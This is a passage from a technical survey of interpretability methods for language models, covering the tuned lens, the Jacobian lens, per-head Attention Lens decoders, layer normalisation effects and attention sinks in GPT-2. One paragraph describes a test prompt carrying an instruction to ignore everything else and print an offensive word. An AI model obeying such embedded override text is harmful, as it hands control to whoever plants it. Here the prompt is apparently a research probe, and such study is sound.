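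The lens gets better at predicting the output, but this doesn't mean it shows what a layer contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out that a question was about Mars before answering "red". From 38% of the way through the model onwards, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, with "Mars" lower on its list, if it appeared at all. The lens had learned to predict the kind of answer that was coming, which obscured the intermediate step.

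In the same comparison, the learned matrix in early layers was effectively the identity, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. Without that constant, the two lenses gave nearly identical probabilities. The constant is the same for every input, so the improvement came from a better estimate of typical text, not from anything the early layers had computed about the prompt.

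Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, applied the idea to individual heads. They trained a separate decoder for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, as follows:

1. They ran the model on text from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and took the vector a head wrote.
2. They multiplied that vector by a trainable matrix with 768 rows and one column per token, which gave a score for each token in the vocabulary.
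3. They compared the resulting probabilities with the model's final output, using KL divergence.
4. They adjusted the matrix to reduce the difference, and repeated this for about 250,000 steps.

Each decoder has about 38 million parameters. Together they have 5.5 billion, over 30 times as many as GPT-2 small. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for each layer's 12 decoders, or roughly 14,400 in total. A decoder this large can learn many associations between a head's output and the model's final prediction, whether or not the head causes that prediction.

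Suppose a head copies "France" to the last position of "The capital of France is", and a later MLP layer turns it into "Paris". The model's final output is "Paris", so the head's decoder learns to convert the vector for "France" into "Paris". A word-list test that used this decoder would label the head "country to capital", although the MLP layer supplies the capital. Measuring the head's direct effect on the logits would expose the mistake, but ablating the head would not, because without the copied "France" the MLP layer would be less likely to produce "Paris".

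The decoder can use a head's output as a clue to the answer even if the head doesn't contribute to that answer. For example, the head might write something that merely tends to occur in texts about France. If the head writes the same vector every time, its output carries no information about the answer, and the decoder's best prediction is a fixed set of probabilities that favours common tokens.

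An example from *Attention Lens* looks much like this last case. For the prompt "Correct the grammar in this sentence: The apple are red.", the decoder for head 9.8 ranked mostly punctuation and function words in its top 50 tokens, starting with a line break, an opening bracket, "and", "a" and "in". None of the 50 had to do with apples, colours or grammar. This could mean that the head wrote little of interest for this prompt, or that it wrote something that didn't help to predict the model's output.

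The decoder does respond to the prompt in other cases. When Sakarvadia and colleagues added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list for the same head included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich", although it still contained the line break, "a", "and" and "of". The head's output therefore carried information about the topic. The list can't show whether the head raised the scores of those words or the decoder had learned which words usually follow in texts on that topic.

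Sakarvadia and colleagues recognise that the training target may be wrong. They suggest relating a head's output to the model's input instead of its prediction, and call the best choice of target an open problem. They also report that their decoders give richer interpretations than the unembedding does, but leave quantitative evaluation to future work. Richer interpretations are weak evidence that a decoder is better, because one trained on the model's answers would produce sensible words even for a head that did little.

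As a control, a researcher could train a second decoder on mismatched pairs, with a head's outputs from one set of texts and the model's predictions from another. Any words this decoder produces come from the general statistics of the predictions, so the researcher could discount them in the real decoder's list.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also converts vectors from earlier layers, but nobody trains it to match the model's output. Instead, it measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the conversion for layer $\ell$ is

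$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $x_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table of numbers, each of which gives the effect of one entry of the earlier vector on one entry of the final vector. The researchers average these tables over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. To decode a vector, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the final normalisation and the unembedding as usual. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

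In the worked example with three numbers, the later layer adds the third number to the second. The Jacobian includes this addition, so it converts the early head's output from (0.02, −0.01, 1) to (0.02, 0.99, 1). Decoding then correctly puts "cats" and "dogs" at the top. Real layers are not linear, and the effect of a change depends on the rest of the text. Averaging the Jacobian over many texts keeps the effects that are similar across them, while opposite effects cancel out.

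To test the Jacobian lens, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate word, such as "Mars" above, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. It recovered these words more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, but substantial for tasks such as arithmetic and text in several languages. It was ahead even when the average included only 10 sequences.

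On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. This effect on the output is stronger evidence than a readable list that the model uses the directions the lens finds.

But the lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. In most layers, its probabilities were further from the final output than those of the uncorrected logit lens. The researchers regard this as an advantage, since the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the steps leading to it. Ranking the lenses only by next-token prediction would therefore nearly reverse their order.

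The first third of the model remains unreadable even with this correction. The researchers suggest that either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average is too crude to link them to a final layer so far away. One experiment gives some evidence that the model itself changes at that depth. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured which of the two each layer's vector resembled more. In early layers, the vector shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, but it can't show that the earlier layers contain nothing readable.

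### Testing the Jacobian lens on GPT-2

In September 2026, a self-described beginner published a test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The test compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model finally chose, using 60 prompts that had not gone into the average. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, both lenses ranked the token around 220th, one rank apart.

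The differences in GPT-2 small were large. The logit lens had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer, while the Jacobian lens was in the thousands at early layers and reached about 5 to 38 only in the last two. The first version averaged over only 30 sequences. With 150, the median ranks at the first nine layers were:

| Layer tested | Median rank with the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|
| 1st | 11,184 |
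| 2nd | 12,717 |
| 3rd | 9,493 |
| 4th | 3,596 |
| 5th | 4,351 |
| 6th | 1,756 |
| 7th | 2,035 |
| 8th | 457 |
| 9th | 405 |

A programming error is a less likely explanation than it might be for a beginner's project written with AI help, because the code passed two checks. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity, it exactly reproduced the logit lens results, and its derivatives agreed with direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

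Part of the logit lens's success came from the frequency bias. Removing the shared bias worsened its median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, so much of the apparent early prediction was a preference for common tokens. The Jacobian lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from a random ranking. The logit lens still did better at every layer, so the bias doesn't explain the difference between the lenses.

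In one variation of the test, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each $J_\ell$ and set the rest to zero, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. It scored well because it gave nearly the same common tokens for every prompt, and common tokens are often correct. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries involved two of the 768 dimensions, which are known to take unusually large values in GPT-2.

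The same check can be applied to a word-list test by counting how many different tokens rank first across the list. If 100 input words produce only nine top outputs, the decoder may be responsible. A small number doesn't prove an error, though, because a head that turns objects into their categories would also send many words to a few outputs. Reading the tokens helps to distinguish the two cases. "Animal" and "tool" suggest categories, while commas and spaces suggest a decoder bias.

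The test on GPT-2 is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than the size of the differences suggests. The original researchers had also found the lens to be the worst of three on the test's main measure. The test didn't look for intermediate words, where they had found the lens to have an advantage. The largest model tested had 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The original researchers leave open whether small models have readable intermediate content like that they found in Claude.

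The small number of sequences is a weaker objection, because 10 were enough for an advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and going from 30 to 150 made little difference in GPT-2. The choice of positions mattered much more. Leaving the first 16 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The rank was still improving at that point, so leaving out more positions may improve it further. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several positions did not help meaningfully.

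The test's results for later positions are harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens predicted words less well than the logit lens at each of the next five positions in both models, and in GPT-2 medium the gap was larger at the fifth position than at the first. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions, which might have been expected to help it predict words further ahead. These results don't contradict those on Claude, but they give little reason to prefer the Jacobian lens for decoding heads in GPT-2, where much of the word-list evidence comes from.

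### From the residual stream to single heads

All the lens comparisons above used the residual stream, which is the sum of everything written to it so far. The tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$ corrects the stream as a whole and can't be divided among the heads, so a researcher who decodes one head has to leave it out. In early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from that constant, so without it the two lenses are very close.

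The Jacobian lens is easier to apply to a head, because multiplying the stream by $J_\ell$ gives the same result as multiplying each component's output by $J_\ell$ and adding the results. It may suit single heads better than the stream, since a derivative describes small changes and one head's output is a fairly small part of the total. Unlike vocabulary decoding, it includes effects that pass through the queries and keys of later heads. But it would probably still miss the S-inhibition heads in the sentence about Mary and John. Their effect depends on which name the later heads would otherwise copy, so it should largely cancel out in an average over unrelated texts.

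*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes a copying test for single heads that avoids two of the errors described above. The researchers passed the Jacobian lens's direction for each token through a head's OV matrix and compared the output with the directions for all the tokens. A head scores well if the output is closest to the input direction. The comparison uses cosines, so tokens with long vectors have no advantage. The researchers then subtracted the head's score on random directions. A head that passes everything through unchanged therefore scores zero, whereas it would look like a perfect copier in an ordinary test on GPT-2.

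They combined this score with a measure of how strongly each head responds to the token directions, and selected the top 1% of heads in the layers where the lens is readable. Removing these heads changed much of what the lens showed at later layers. At the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 decoded tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so looking only at these predictions would have revealed little of what the selected heads do.

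## How normalisation changes the result

The formulas so far leave out layer normalisation, which affects a word-list test both before a head reads a word's vector and before the unembedding. Some steps of normalisation can't change which token ranks first for a word, but others can put "the" at the top of a head's ranking even though the head does nothing to "the".

### What the two normalisations compute

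The two common versions, which Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, sets out side by side, are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r}\odot\gamma$$

For a vector $x$ with 768 entries, $\mu$ is the average entry, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries, and $r$ is the square root of the average squared entry. The model learns a gain and a shift for each entry, collected in $\gamma$ and $\beta$ respectively, and $\odot$ multiplies each entry by its own gain. GPT-2 uses the first version, LayerNorm. Llama 2 uses the second, RMSNorm, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so it neither subtracts the mean nor adds a shift.

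After the subtraction and division, and before the gains, every vector in GPT-2 small has the same length, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7. Multiplying the input by a positive number therefore does not change the output. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) uses this property to explain what the final normalisation does during training. In a word-list test, the same property means that a token with a long embedding has no advantage over one with a short embedding when they reach a head.

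### Which steps can change a ranking

Write the mean subtraction as a matrix $C$, and the gains as diagonal matrices, $D_1$ before the head and $D_f$ before the unembedding. If a head gives all its attention to a word with vector $x$, its direct contribution to the logits is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_f}\left(\frac{x\,C D_1}{\sigma_1} + \beta_1\right) W_{OV}\, C D_f\, W_U$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the spread of $x$, $\sigma_f$ is the spread of the whole final residual stream, and $\beta_1$ is the shift before the head. The final shift $\beta_f$ adds a separate term, $\beta_f W_U$, to the model's logits. It adds this term once and independently of any head.

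If $\beta_1$ is zero, both divisors factor out, and the formula is one row of scores multiplied by the positive number $1/(\sigma_1\sigma_f)$. The tokens keep their order, so a top-k hit rate computed without the divisors is still correct. If $\beta_1$ is not zero, it adds the same vector for every word. The size of the word's own part relative to that vector then depends on $\sigma_1$, so $\sigma_1$ can change the ranking.

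The gains can change a ranking even without any shifts. In the earlier model with four tokens, suppose a head writes (2, 1). "Cat", with the vector (1, −1), scores 1, and "dogs", with the vector (−1, 1), scores −1. If the final gains are 1 and 3, the head's output becomes (2, 3), so "cat" scores −1 and "dogs" scores 1. A test that leaves out the gains would put these two tokens in the wrong order.

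In such a small model, subtracting the mean can erase a word's whole vector. The vector for "cats", (1, 1), becomes (0, 0), so nothing that reads the stream through layer normalisation could detect it. In GPT-2 small, the subtraction removes only one direction out of 768. But a researcher who skips it may decode a part of the head's output that layer normalisation would remove. That part raises or lowers each token's score according to the sum of the entries in the token's unembedding vector.

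The divisors matter when a researcher compares words. Suppose one token's vector points in the same direction as another's but is five times as long. The longer vector's entries in the raw table $M$ are five times as large, but after normalisation the head would write the same thing for both tokens. The long vectors that dominate lists of a table's largest entries therefore have an advantage that normalisation removes in the model.

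Tests that use the effective embedding must also account for a third normalisation, the one before the first MLP layer. The divisor here can affect even a single word's ranking, because the MLP is non-linear and doubling the length of its input can change the direction of its output as well as the size. Researchers should therefore run this layer with its own normalisation in place.

### Scores, probabilities and shared shifts

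Rescaling a head's output vector changes the probabilities decoded from it, but not the ranking of the tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the vector is ten times as long, the scores are 20, 10 and 0, and the first token's probability rises above 0.9999, which looks like near certainty. A probability decoded from a single head therefore depends on how the researcher scaled its output, so it is safer to report scores or ranks.

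The final shift can distort the result more, because including it makes even the ranking of words depend on the scale of the head's output. Suppose a head's output gives "river" a score of 2, "bank" 1.5 and "the" 0, and the final shift adds 3 to the score of "the" for every input and nothing to the other two. The decoded ranking is then "the", "river", "bank", and the head appears to promote "the". If the head's output were twice as long, "river" would score 4 and the other two words 3, so "river" would come first.

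TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for an open-source interpretability library, shows that the final shift in GPT-2 small raises "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary". Across the demo's eight prompts, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 3.55 on average. The demo cancels the shift by using each prompt twice, once with each name as the right answer. In a word-list test, common names would keep the advantage, as frequent tokens generally do.

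Suppression can be measured by reversing the signs of the OV matrix or of the finished row of scores, and the shift also makes these two methods give different results. In the river example, the head does not affect "the", but reversing the matrix and then adding the shift gives −2, −1.5 and 3, so "the" appears to be the token the head suppresses most. Reversing the finished row gives −2, −1.5 and −3, which puts "the" last.

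### Folding, centring and frozen divisors

The usual remedy for the gains is to fold them into the next matrix. Ferrando and colleagues give the algebra for a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)\,W + b = \frac{x}{\sigma}\left(C D\, W\right) + \left(\beta W + b\right)$$

The first bracket becomes the layer's new weights and the second becomes its new bias. Only the division by $\sigma$ remains a separate step. The model's output stays exactly the same, so for a word-list test this is a more convenient way to include the gains.

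Folding changes the weight matrices, so GPT-2's unembedding is no longer the transpose of its embedding. A table $M$ built from folded weights therefore differs from one built from the original weights, and researchers should say which they used. They can also easily apply the gains twice by loading a model with folded weights and then running the original normalisation formula on the head's output.

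TransformerLens centres every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that the vectors it writes have an average entry of zero and the later normalisation has no mean to subtract. This is harmless in GPT-2, where everything that reads the stream subtracts the mean first. It would change the computation in a model with RMS normalisation, which does not subtract the mean, so later layers can use it. The library can also centre the unembedding, which subtracts the average score over the vocabulary from every row. This leaves each ranking unchanged and makes an entry easier to read, as the effect on a token compared with the average token.

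Neither method removes the division, which depends on the whole vector. Researchers who decode a component from a real prompt usually save the divisor from that run and use it for every component. The contributions then add up exactly, setting aside the shift. In the demo, decoding the final stream this way gives an average difference of 3.552 logits between the two names, the same as the model's own output.

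A frozen divisor shows what a head contributes to the total, but this can differ from what happens when one removes the head. Without the head, the stream has a different spread, so the model divides everything else by a different number. Let $x$ be the final stream after centring, $h$ the head's output and $W_U$ the folded unembedding. The effect of removing the head minus the frozen estimate is

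$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(x-h)}\right)(x-h)\,W_U$$

The second factor contains the scores from everything except the head. These can be large, so a small change in the divisor can outweigh the head's contribution. Suppose the rest of the model gives a token 30 logits and the head adds 0.3. If the divisor falls by 1% when the head is removed, the 30 logits become 30.3. The token's score barely changes, although the frozen estimate of the head's effect is 0.3.

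In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen estimate of each head's effect in GPT-2 small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Part of this error may not matter for predictions, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

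The frozen estimate is the better measure for labelling a head. The term it leaves out is a multiple of the scores that the rest of the model produces, so it contains no information about the words the head writes. The 49% therefore doesn't mean that half the labels from word-list tests are wrong. However, the frozen estimate can be badly off when used to predict how much the model's output would change without the head.

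A researcher who decodes a single head should leave out the final shift, because adding it to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would count it 144 times.

### Normalising a head's output by itself

Some researchers apply the complete final normalisation to a head's output as if it were the whole residual stream. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) defines the logit lens this way for every decoded vector, including head outputs. This method divides each head's output by its own spread, so two heads that write in the same direction look identical even if one writes a vector 100 times as long. The sum of the heads' decoded scores also no longer matches anything the model computes.

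Their results show that the lost information matters. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is" and compared the top 50 tokens decoded from each head with the top 50 from the layer's combined attention output. Only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many tokens with the combined output. A readable list from a head with a short output vector may therefore have little to do with what the layer as a whole adds to the stream.

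The method also adds the final shift to each head. Katz and Belinkov checked whether this biases the results by decoding pairs of random vectors. Two random selections of 50 tokens from the vocabulary would share about one token per 20 pairs, while the decoded lists shared about one per 10. This overlap is still very low, perhaps because the division scales even a tiny vector up to full length, which makes its scores large compared with the shift. The bias would usually be worse if the shift were added after dividing by the real stream's spread, since most heads' scores would then be small.

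Wang and colleagues also applied the final normalisation in their copying test for GPT-2 small, but their main result probably still holds. They treated every head the same way, so a preference for common names can't explain the gap between the name movers and the average head.

### Layer norms as filters of meaning

Katz and Belinkov also used the same 100 prompts to decode the residual stream just before and just after the normalisation that precedes the heads. Function words such as "the", "a" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most. In layer 15, normalisation removed "the", "not" and "a" from the top ten tokens. In layer 13, it moved "the" from first place to tenth. They found a similar pattern for the normalisation before the MLP layers and concluded that layer norms act as semantic filters.

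The decoder applies the final normalisation to both vectors, which removes any difference in their mean or spread. The change must therefore come from the learned gains and shifts, not from the subtraction and division before the heads. The shifts are the same for every text, so part of what looks like filtering may be a fixed penalty on function words. Random vectors gave a different distribution of gains and losses, which suggests that the content of the stream matters too.

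The result does not establish that the model uses this as a filter. The model never applies the unembedding to the normalised vector that a head reads, and Katz and Belinkov did not intervene on the model to test the idea. All their prompts were also factual statements that the model completed correctly, so the right answer was always a content word. The result is still a good reason to include the gains and shifts in a word-list test, because without them function words may be too prominent in the vector the head receives.

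Decoding the same vectors without the final normalisation was also a mistake in their experiments, because the top tokens then had little to do with the prompts or with what the model went on to write.

### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Researchers can train the model to work without the division instead of correcting for it. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim replaced the spread at each position with a constant, its average over a few prompts. The remaining steps are linear apart from fixed shifts, so he could fold them into neighbouring matrices.

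Replacing every divisor at once broke the model beyond repair, so he replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, on about 500 million tokens in total. The normalisation steps before the heads' value vectors, which feed the OV circuit, were more sensitive to replacement than those before the queries and keys. His best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model trained for the same time with layer normalisation intact.

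Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, with an extra training penalty to keep the spread similar across positions. Kanavalau and colleagues later faded out the division in all the chosen layers together. They tried this both with and without the final normalisation. These are the losses on OpenWebText:

| GPT-2 model | Normalisation kept | All removed (2025) | All but the final one removed (2026) | All removed (2026) |
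|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The differences are small, so language models of this kind can work almost as well without the division. Heimersheim takes this as evidence that freezing divisors probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the original model doesn't work with constant divisors until it is trained further. Freezing the divisor from a real run is also a milder approximation than using one constant for every position.

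Removing layer normalisation clearly helps in attributing outputs to components. With no division left, a head's decoded contribution equals the effect of subtracting its output from the final stream, and the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured falls to zero. A model trained for the same time with layer normalisation had an error of 58%, so further training alone doesn't explain the drop. The 2026 models that keep the final normalisation don't get this benefit, because they still have the division that causes the error.

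The benefit of removing layer normalisation is also limited to direct effects. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing a vector inside the model. The estimates were no better in models without layer normalisation, which many researchers had blamed for the errors. The errors probably come from other non-linear steps in attention and the MLP layers.

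The models without normalisation are overconfident, and this difference from the originals matters for interpretation. In GPT-2 medium, certain neurons in the last MLP layer affect all logits about equally and seem to regulate confidence through the division in the final normalisation. Replacing their activity with its average raised the original model's loss but made no difference in the model without normalisation. A head could in principle work the same way, by writing a long vector in directions the unembedding ignores. This would increase the spread that normalisation divides by and shrink every other component's scores, but a word-list test would not detect the effect.

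Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normalisation is hard to remove. If the right token is already ahead, scaling up all the scores reduces the loss, as in the example where scores of 20, 10 and 0 gave near certainty. With the final normalisation in place, the model can't reduce the loss by lengthening its last vector. Without it, the scores of their small test models grew rapidly during training until the researchers added a penalty on the vector's length.

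Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalisation also changes attention, with the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token falling from 55% to 45%. It is an open question whether findings from the retrained model carry over to the original, as Heimersheim says of his own model. Researchers should check a label found in one model by running the same word list through the corresponding head in the other.

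### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates in the residual stream take far larger values than the rest. Measures that treat all coordinates alike, such as length and cosine similarity, can then depend mostly on those few.

Suppose two vectors each have 768 entries. The last entry is 50 in both, and the other 767 are chosen independently at random to be 1 or −1. The squared length of each vector is 767 + 2,500 = 3,267, and the last entry contributes 77% of it. The cosine similarity is therefore about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77, which would normally indicate that the vectors are closely related. The large entry also raises the standard deviation from about 1 to 2.06, so after normalisation the other entries are about half as large as they would be without the large entry.

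A coordinate with very large values may have little effect on the decoded words if its gain in the final normalisation is small, but it still dominates any length or similarity computed from the raw vectors. This can distort both the strength ratio and comparisons between a head's input and output. Katz and Belinkov cite earlier studies in which ignoring these coordinates improved similarity measures, but ignoring them while running the model seriously reduced its performance. A researcher can therefore leave them out when comparing vectors but should keep them when running the model.

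Katz and Belinkov also found a likely source in GPT-2 medium. Each of the last six MLP layers has at least one neuron that is among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons write unusually long vectors with a few extreme entries. When decoded, the vectors spread probability over many tokens, and in each layer at least one favours function words. The researchers suggest that these neurons add a nearly constant term to the stream.

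The first position in a text is an extreme case. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, the vector there grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 at the attention layer numbered 3, while vectors at other positions stay much shorter. A post about the same research, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, places the jump at layer 2 in GPT-2 small and reports that the length falls back in the last few layers. Between the jump and the later fall, normalisation shrinks the part of the vector specific to the first word before a head reads it. A test that runs the model on a prompt should therefore put another token before the first word, as the TransformerLens demo does with GPT-2's end-of-text token.

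## How context changes what a head does to a word

A word in a sentence differs from the same word in a list in three ways. The head may barely attend to it, earlier layers have added information from the sentence to its vector, and other words contribute to the same output. Suppose the word is at position $j$, and write its vector as $w + c_j$, where $w$ is the vector a weight-based test would use and $c_j$ is whatever the model has added in this sentence. The head's output at position $i$ is then

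$$h_i = a_{ij}\,(w + c_j)\,W_{OV} + \sum_{k \neq j} a_{ik}\, x_k\, W_{OV}$$

A weight-based test sets $c_j$ to zero and $a_{ij}$ to 1, which also removes the other words.

Suppose a head raises the score of "salt" by 10 logits when it gives the bare word all its attention. In a sentence about salt and pepper, the earlier layers have changed the vector at "salt", so that full attention would now raise the score by only 8. The head actually gives "salt" 2% of its attention, "pepper" 8% and the token that opens the text 90%. At full attention, "pepper" would lower the score of "salt" by 3, and the opening token would not affect it. The effect on "salt" changes as each difference comes in:

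| What the calculation includes | Effect on the score of "salt" |
|---|---|
| Bare word, full attention | +10 |
| Vector from the sentence, full attention | +8 |
| Vector from the sentence, 2% attention | +0.16 |
| All words in the sentence | −0.08 |

A list would label this a strong copying head, but in the sentence it slightly lowers the word it is supposed to copy.

### Attention to the first position

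Heads often give most of their attention to the opening token, which researchers then call an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, maths problems and code. From the fourth layer to the eleventh, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average.

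Heads probably need such a default position because their attention weights always sum to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by training models with an extra position that always contributed a vector of zeros. The heads put their spare attention there instead of on the first token, and the models performed about as well as models without it.

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured how little the first token contributes in ordinary models. It compared the lengths of value vectors, the compressed vectors that a head passes on, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The first token's median length was between 0.05 and 0.30 of the typical length in the same head. If the ratio in the example above is 0.1, the first token's 90% of the attention contributes about as much as the 8% on "pepper".

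In GPT-2, the sink depends on the position and not on the word there. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced it to a term in the attention score that is the same whichever token is attending. The first MLP layer turns the first position's vector into one with very large values in three of the 768 coordinates, and the heads' query biases favour keys with large values in those coordinates. The researchers then changed parts of this mechanism:

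| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's embedding | 56.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |

### Single words, long lists and carrier sentences

The run-based version of the test can use one-word prompts. The word can then attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of 1. But it also occupies the first position, where every word's vector has the same few very large values. A hundred words run one at a time may therefore produce similar rankings because they share that position, rather than because the head treats them alike.

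Putting a start token before the word avoids this. But the word can then attend to the start token as well as to itself, and in many heads in the middle and late layers it probably will. The head's whole output may then contain very little from the word. A safer method is to take the word's vector from the run and pass it through the OV matrix separately.

With GPT-2, one could also run the lone word with a later position's vector, which should largely prevent it from becoming a sink. This would not work with Llama-2, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. Llama-2 can still distinguish the first token because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never brings that token information from other tokens. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that Llama-2's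 first attention layer marks the first token, as it would a lone word, and that a single neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector.

Repeating the word doesn't help either. Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a word on its own with its output for the same word repeated up to 500 times after a short prefix. The outputs became more alike with more repetitions, because the prefix received a smaller share of the attention. The repeated words then activated the same neuron and became sinks themselves. The researchers also produced sinks with groups of similar tokens, without exact repetition. They designed these groups as an attack, so an ordinary list of synonyms may not have this effect, but checking a list for unusually long vectors is still worthwhile.

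A long list of different words lets earlier words influence later ones. By the time a model reaches "horse" in "cat, dog, horse", it probably already represents the text as a list of animals, and a head may attend from "horse" to "cat". The order of the list matters too. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) points out that in models that apply position inside the attention calculation, a head could favour one word over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. A preliminary look at Pythia models did not rule this out. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the results removes effects that belong to a particular order, but not effects that come from all the words being animals.

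A carrier sentence looks more like ordinary text, but its other words also affect the scores. "This is a document about salt" makes some next words likely before the head does anything with "salt". It may also make copying more or less likely, as the prompts for head 8.11 of GPT-2 small did. Running the same sentence with "sugar" in place of "salt" and subtracting the scores removes what the sentence contributes regardless of the word, but not effects that depend on both, such as a cooking sentence bringing out a particular meaning of "salt".

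### The first layer: tokens and positions

A first-layer head reads a word's vector before any other word has influenced it. Context can still affect how much attention the word gets and what else goes into the head's output.

The decomposition of GPT-2's first-layer attention scores in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, mentioned earlier, has six terms. With $e$ for a token's embedding, $p$ for a position vector and $\sigma$ for the spread that layer normalisation divides by, the score before the softmax is

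$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^{\top} + b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ is the head's QK matrix and $b$ comes from its query bias, both with the fixed parts of layer normalisation folded in. The first two terms compare token with token and position with position, and the next two compare token with position. The last two depend only on the word that might receive attention.

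To see which terms matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how much the attention changed. In heads 1 and 7, the two mixed terms had less effect than the others, so a table of token preferences and a separate table of position preferences describe most of what determines attention in these heads.

In the token comparison, the current token can change how strongly a head attends to a given word. When the current token is "iens", head 7 attends most strongly, out of all 50,257 tokens, to " sap", which precedes it in "sapiens". The token "Al", as in "Aliens", comes second. Across the vocabulary, head 7's attention strengths predict which pairs of tokens often occur together, with an average score of 0.88, where chance is 0.5. Head 1 scores 0.40 because it attends more strongly to tokens identical to the current one. A test that feeds " sap" through either head's OV matrix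 can't detect this difference.

One of the terms that do not depend on the attending word is a particular problem for lists of common words. In head 7, this term has a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head tends to give more attention to rare words whatever the current token. It would therefore normally give relatively little attention to many words on a common-word list. The correlation in head 1 is weaker, at −0.31.

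Gibson shows that, for some first-layer heads, treating each word's contribution as fixed works well even in running text. The method approximates attention as a position preference multiplied by a token preference, normalized so the weights sum to 1. For six heads, the approximation typically put only about 5% of the attention on different positions than the model did.

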